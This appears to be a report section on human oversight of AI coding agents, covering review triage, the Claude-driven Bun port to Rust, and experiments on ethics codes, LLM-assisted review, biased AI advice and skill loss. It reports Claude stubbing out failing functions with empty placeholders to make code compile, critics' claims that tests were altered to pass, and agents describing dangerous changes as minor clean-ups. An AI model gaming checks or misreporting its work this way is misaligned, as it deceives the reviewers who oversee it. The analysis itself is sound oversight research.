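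The third layer is human judgment. People focus on what is hard to write down as a rule, such as whether a change fits the system's design and whether the team can maintain it. One interviewee described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another said that AI-generated changes accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it.

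The study interviewed only five people, drawn from a survey of 50 alumni of the first author's Swiss institution, and one of them is the paper's co-author. A single researcher coded the interviews, with help from ChatGPT on tasks such as translation. Four of the five later discussed the preliminary findings with him, which reduces the risk of misquotation. The study records what practitioners say they do and does not measure whether the layers prevent faults. The architect also doubted that his methods would work on old systems with inconsistent code, and billing software often runs on such systems.

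### Choosing the changes that need a person

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and monitor which code people no longer read, but they do not say how to choose those pull requests. As a starting point, one of Stolze and Strässle's interviewees suggested that a short-lived prototype may not need anyone to understand its individual lines, but a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement.

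A team could combine this with reversibility and ease of verification, the properties used earlier to compare the sample tasks, and ask three questions about each kind of change. The order matters because an easy answer to the first question makes the others unnecessary.

1. **Consequence:** How bad would it be if the change were wrong and nobody noticed for a month? If the answer is "a misaligned button", automated checks are enough.
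2. **Reversibility:** Could the team undo the effects quickly and without loss? If not, a person has to approve the change first.
3. **Verifiability:** Would an automated check catch the fault that matters most? If so, the person can spend her time examining the check. If not, she has to read the change itself.

Suppose the ten engineers classify 50 of their 100 weekly changes as routine. Automated checks approve these, and the engineers carefully review a random six of them, which takes three hours. They spend 20 minutes on each of 36 ordinary changes, or twelve hours, and an hour on each of the 14 most dangerous. The total is 29 hours, just within their limit. The random sample is worth three hours because it is the only way to find out how often the automated checks miss something.

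The sorting is the weak point, because an engineer with a target to meet has a reason to call her change routine, and an agent may describe a dangerous change as a small clean-up. The team should sort by facts that a program can check, such as which files and tables a change touches. A script that alters the invoice table would always go to the engineer who owns that table. The date library upgrade would pass unless the library also handled passwords or payments.

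As with approval gates, the method doesn't help with individual work-item assignments. The team would have to ask the three questions about a year of assignments, which would send the decision to a person and to the developers it affects.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. According to his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in eleven days, using about 50 automated workflows, with one engineer supervising. Up to 64 instances of Claude worked at once. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year.

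He wanted to get rid of memory errors, such as using memory the program has already released. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors before the program can run.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had the results written into a guide. For each piece of code, one instance of Claude wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious faults, including one that would have made the program free the same memory twice.

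When something went wrong, Sumner usually changed the process instead of the code. For example, when he asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

#### What the tests checked

Sumner's main evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript and could therefore check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, its 60,624 tests made nearly 1.39 million checks. He merged the translation on 14 May, once the suite had passed on all six platforms, and says he didn't skip or delete any tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports critics' claims that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Both accounts could be true, since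 altering a test is different from skipping or deleting it.

The old version of Bun defined what the new one should do, and years of tests recorded much of that behavior. Few programs have such a good specification. An agent that adds multi-currency invoices, for example, has no earlier version of the feature to match.

#### What nobody could have read

The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second without sleep would take 11.7 days, longer than the port itself took. Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" alongside the original and checked that the reviewing instances were catching discrepancies. He does not claim to have read all of it, and he does not mention anyone who read the rest.

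By July he knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and no longer did. He says the team fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust's release builds dropped a line that Zig would have run, which broke part of the development server. The debug builds that programmers use for testing still worked. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have missed the problem too.

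A reader would have had a better chance of catching another fault. Claude had set the limit on stored file names to a provisional value and marked it as provisional in a comment. The comment stayed in the merged code, and the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, a number some real projects exceeded. A search for words like "stand-in" might have found the comment in seconds, without anyone reading a million lines.

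#### Later corrections

After the merge, the team ran eleven rounds of AI security review and started continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The fuzzing led to around 15 further pull requests, which people review. About 4% of the Rust code was in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot guarantee correct use of memory.

Outside summaries list more repairs. *2026 W20* (kt3k, 2026) describes memory faults that a new checking tool found in the week of the merge. kt3k (2026) also lists a June fix for a function that had reported every data stream as unlocked. Neither summary attributes these faults to the port, and some may have been in the Zig version. Some of the 166 issues that *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) reports as fixed in October may also have been in the Zig version.

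The port also solved problems for users. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in production, repeated a test in which the old version used more and more memory until the system shut it down. The Rust version stayed at roughly 118 megabytes or less. This evidence is useful because it comes from a user, whereas Sumner works for the company that sells Claude and used one of its unreleased models for the port.

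#### Whether one supervisor was enough

By the three questions, the consequences of a fault were serious, since people download Bun over 22 million times a month. Much of Bun's behaviour was easy to verify with the tests. The port was also reversible at first, because users could stay on the last Zig version and the team offered the Rust version only as a preview.

But Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, two months before Bun's stable release. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, checked his own installation in July and found a Bun version number that had not yet been publicly released. Claude Code can run commands on its users' computers, and restoring the old version cannot undo the theft of a password through a memory fault. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the switch, apart from a faster start. This is reassuring about crashes but is little evidence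 about undiscovered security holes.

Several engineers could have examined the parts that the tests could not check, such as unsafe blocks, provisional values and differences between debug and release builds, before Claude Code's users received the program. This would have been a better use of their time than reading every line. Sumner publicly accepted accountability by merging the change himself and publishing the regressions. But he alone decided that the evidence was sufficient, and his employer had an interest in that decision.

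### More code than releases

According to Bun (2026), the stable version came out on 20 August, fourteen weeks after an eleven-day port. The release also contained many new features, so the port was not the only reason for the wait. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, a complaint by a user, Piirainen, from shortly before the release, lists a series of missed release dates. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also counted 15,800 commits in a month from the project's bot and 790 from Sumner, and even a very capable engineer can't read twenty times as many changes as he makes.

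Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap between writing software and releasing it. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Limited review capacity could explain part of the difference. Developers may also put more changes into each release or write code nobody ends up needing.

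It is also unclear whether customers of the company that doubled its pull requests received twice as many improvements, because he and his colleagues had no access to its release records. If they did not, the company accepted less thorough review in return for a much smaller benefit than its target suggested.

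## Experiments on whether guidelines and human checks change results

Records like those of the 802 developers can show that people review less, but they can't show what would have happened under a different rule. Experiments can test that on a small scale. A principle such as human oversight can protect data such as invoices only if engineers make different decisions because of it, their checks catch faults, and they keep the skill to check while agents do more of the work. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, though often with people who were not using a coding agent.

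### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code serves that purpose. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

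Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. In each of 11 scenarios, participants then chose one of two actions or answered that they were unsure. The researchers favoured scenarios on which people had disagreed in a trial run, because people don't need a code to make easy choices.

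The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario, similar to Volkswagen's emissions scandal, involved writing software that evades a test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write the software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen the code.

This is good evidence against a very large effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the test would reliably detect only differences of roughly 25 percentage points or more. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code chose the same action, compared with 59% of those who had not. The gap among students was similar and in the same direction. With 11 scenarios, one such gap may well be due to chance.

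The comparison group had also read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only the added effect of the code of ethics beyond that general statement. Participants said what they would do, and they may act less ethically at work.

Other research is divided. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several studies to support the view that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. But McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code of ethics, and two that found no effect.

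They also found, without having planned to test it, that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal after the questionnaire had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had been. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the scandal itself may not have changed anyone's mind. Still, a team could easily test whether such stories affect decisions by putting the story of Lemkin's deleted database next to its rule on production credentials.

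### A code shown once and a rule in a tool

A written code changes an engineer's decision only if she remembers it, recognises that it applies, works out what it requires and is willing to do it. Remembering was easy in the ACM experiment because participants read the code minutes before they decided. It is harder for an engineer who read her company's AI principles in January and has to make a decision about the billing script in June.

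A rule built into a tool depends much less on the engineer than a written guideline does. An agent without permission for an action can't take it, even if the engineer has never read a guideline, and a request for a required approval appears when she has to decide.

Instructions alone did not stop participants from using AI in the pilots for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment on learning that needed a group working without it. In the first pilot, 35% of that group used AI anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% of participants still did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where screen recordings confirmed that nobody in the group used AI. The new platform may also have attracted more careful people, so the improvement can't be attributed to the recordings alone.

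The ACM result is therefore a good reason to doubt the effect of a guideline that exists only on a company wiki, even if developers rate it highly. It gives little reason to doubt Replit's separation of databases. It also does not settle whether a principle can work by persuading a single reader. If the expert group's guidelines persuade one head of engineering to restrict the agent's credentials, the restriction applies even if fifty other engineers never read the guidelines.

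### Reviewing AI-written code

A tool that requires an engineer to approve a change cannot ensure that she reviews it carefully. Required checks are already common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, and 50% required additional human review of high-risk changes. Yet 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

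*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers had LLM-written reviews to help them. The reviews redirected the developers' attention. The developers found more minor issues but no more severe ones, saved no time and felt no more confident. An engineer reviewing the billing script could likewise spend her half-hour on the badly named variables in an LLM's list and never ask about invoices without a currency.

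The same paper cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and the average pull request took longer to close.

Developers may like such help anyway. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of a review assistant. One presented a complete LLM review at the start, and the other answered questions when the reviewer asked. Developers generally preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the pull request was. The first version is also more likely to steer a reviewer's attention, so a company that chooses the version developers prefer could end up with the less safe one.

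Labels are another possible remedy. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code that the researchers had either labelled as LLM-generated or left unlabelled. Participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not examine it more closely. If this result holds more widely, LLVM's label may lengthen reviews without making reviewers read more closely. But the sample was small, and a label can still help a maintainer decide which contributions to review first.

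#### Security flaws

People may also misjudge how safe AI-written code is. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) summarises a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which participants with AI assistants wrote less secure code and often rated their insecure solutions as secure. Models have improved greatly since then, so the flaws in their code will have changed, but people may still be overconfident in it.

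More recently, *SWE-chat* (2026) compared commits (saved sets of changes) from real work with coding agents by how much of the code the agent had written. A security scanner found vulnerabilities in vibe-coded commits at about 3.8 times the rate for human-only code and 3.2 times the rate for code that people and agents wrote together. The rate for joint work was thus about 1.2 times the human-only rate. This is consistent with people catching most of the agent's additional flaws. But developers choose when to vibe-code, and if they do so mainly for prototypes that nobody intends to secure, the kind of project could explain much of the gap.

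Scanners also miss many vulnerabilities. *Broken by Default* (2026) had AI models write programs and used a mathematical proof tool to confirm that 90 of them were vulnerable. CodeQL, a widely used scanner, flagged none of the 90. A team that relies on a scanner as its automated check should therefore test it on known faults first.

The models did better when reviewing their own work. When the researchers returned 89 of these programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models identified 70 as vulnerable (79%). A second look by the same model therefore seems useful, but every program in this test was vulnerable, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. The request also told the models what kind of fault to look for. A model that had wrongly assumed that all old invoices are in euros would get no such hint, and a security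 review would probably not correct that mistake.

### Professionals who oversaw a biased AI

The experiment closest to assigning work items is about hiring and lending. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates.

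First, 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and then decided how much of a loan to repay. Models trained on these results recommended whom to hire or lend to. A "generic" model used each applicant's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model did not receive gender or nationality.

Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI advice, a third received advice from the fair model and a third from the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they chose added well or repaid more, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

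The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. With the generic model, their choices shifted against women and Italians. With the fair model, they showed less gender bias, but their own prejudices still affected whom they chose.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported at a conference that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they did not follow it blindly. Tossing a coin to choose between two applicants would match the recommendation about half the time. The bias still affected the choices because the overseers did not reject the discriminatory model's recommendations any more often than the fair model's. This is understandable, since each choice looks reasonable alone and a skewed pattern is hard to notice in twelve pairs. A software team lead who approves the agent's assignments every Monday has the same difficulty.

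In interviews afterwards, participants generally put their employer's interests before fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, which is in effect an oversight criterion. The researchers recommend auditing both the results of joint decisions and the overrides, because overseers sometimes overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. A company could, for example, check every quarter who had received the hard work items.

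The setting was artificial, since the "job" consisted of adding numbers and 100 points were worth €4.30. Gaudeul and colleagues also didn't compare trained overseers with untrained ones, so the experiment can't show whether the training that Article 26 of the AI Act requires would help.

Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine ran an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. This gives some reason to doubt that experience alone is enough, and it supports Green's critique of oversight policies. But the same article also gives examples of success, including child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

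### What people add to an AI system's decisions

The result of a single experiment may depend on its task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI performed alone, and the two performed together.

The comparison across such different tasks uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A negative g means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

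| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that require a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that create content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one set of experiments, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. But in classifying birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

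Approving a pull request is a decision of this kind. In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final choice after receiving the AI's input. A tired reviewer of the library upgrade may well be less accurate than the tests and the agent, and her involvement could make the result slightly worse. The engineer who owns the invoice table probably has knowledge of old records that the agent lacks, so her review is more likely to help. This is another reason to choose reviewers by their knowledge of the system instead of their seniority.

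However, accuracy is an incomplete measure of an approval gate, because some errors do much more harm than others. Suppose an engineer wrongly holds back nine good scripts but stops one that would have destroyed a year's invoices. The company should be grateful for her review, but an experiment that weights all errors equally would show her making results worse. It would also leave out the value of having a person who answers for the result.

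The comparison is also strict, because a company often doesn't know in advance whether the engineer or the agent is better at a task. The experiments predate current coding agents. About 85% of the effects involved choosing from a fixed set of options, whereas an engineer who reviews a script can also ask for a different one.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to how well humans and AI performed together. This gives some reason to doubt that an agent's account of its own reasoning will improve review.

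The most relevant gap is the lack of evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave them separate parts of a task in advance, as Ronanki's matrix does. The average effect in those 3 was +0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.42 to +0.87), so the true effect could range from moderate harm to considerable benefit.

### Learning a library with and without AI

An engineer can check an agent's work only if she understands it, and people have traditionally gained that understanding by doing the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI help hinders this learning. Their main experiment involved 52 developers, most of them professionals or freelancers, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

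The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half of them, assigned at random, could ask a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested their understanding of Trio's concepts and their ability to read code that used Trio and find errors in it.

The group with AI scored clearly lower (p = 0.010). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 17 percentage points but also gives it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. This discrepancy hardly matters for the conclusion. The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. The researchers think the group without AI got better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

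Those developers learned more without taking much longer, and the difference in average completion time was not statistically significant. However, four of the 26 people without AI did not finish the second task within the time limit, while everyone with AI did, so the averages may understate how much time AI saved.

#### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

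| How they used AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
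| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People in the last three rows did about as well as those without AI, or better. The two who questioned the assistant about its code took only four and a half minutes longer than those who accepted it without question. If such questions caused the better scores, a company could preserve much of its engineers' understanding with little extra time. But the groups are tiny, and because people chose their own way of working, those who asked questions may be better learners with or without AI.

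#### What this means for human agency

The debugging result matters most for human agency because the engineer needs a similar skill to review the billing script. If agents wrote the last ten conversion scripts, she may never have encountered the errors from which she would have learned what to look for.

The experiment didn't test this situation directly, because the participants used a chat assistant and had to formulate their requests. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require less thought from the user. This is plausible but untested. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so we don't know what either group remembered a month later. The quiz also measured knowledge of Trio, not success at reviewing an agent's code.

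InfoQ (2026) quotes a critic who argues that the study shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. He is right about its scope, since the experiment does not test whether experienced engineers lose skills they leave unused for years. But programmers often have to learn something new, such as a library their team has adopted or, for a newcomer to the sample company, its billing tables. InfoQ also mentions research that found LLM use might not hinder students' performance and could even help it.

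No independent replication seems to have confirmed the result yet. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts practise in a different style from earlier ones, and the difference is consistent with AI use. Its data do not establish that AI caused the change, so it relies on Shen and Tamkin's experiment for the causal claim. A useful replication would have one group of engineers write conversion scripts for three months while another delegated them to an agent, then give both groups an agent-written script with a hidden fault.

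### Testing a rule on whole teams

Most of the direct experimental evidence about coding agents concerns the human check. Anthropic's test with a planted command, for example, used a real coding agent. The experiments on LLM-assisted review and on labels are nearly as direct, because they involve developers reading code. The Joint Research Centre's experiment and the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues cover other kinds of decisions, so they apply only by analogy.

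The evidence that reading a guideline does not change decisions also applies only by analogy, since the ACM experiment took place before developers had AI agents. Shen and Tamkin did study developers who used AI, but it was an assistant that answered questions, not an agent that did the work.

None of these experiments assigned teams to either a guideline-based allocation rule or their usual practice and then counted defects or incidents. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists organisational policies, review procedures and governance frameworks as subjects for future research, which suggests such trials were rare or nonexistent at the time.

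One likely reason is the size of the study required. Suppose each team has two serious incidents a year and the rule would prevent 30% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, researchers would need to observe about 250 incidents, which means following roughly 145 teams for a year, half of them with the rule. They would need more if a few fragile systems caused most of the incidents.

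A trial could be smaller if it used planted faults, because the researchers would control how many there were. They could give 20 teams the rule that the database's owner must run each script on a copy and approve the result, and leave 20 other teams to their usual practice. They would then submit ten faulty scripts to each team on a test system and compare how many each group approved to see whether the rule improves checking. They would also have to record how long good scripts waited, since a team could avoid approving any faulty scripts by approving nothing at all.
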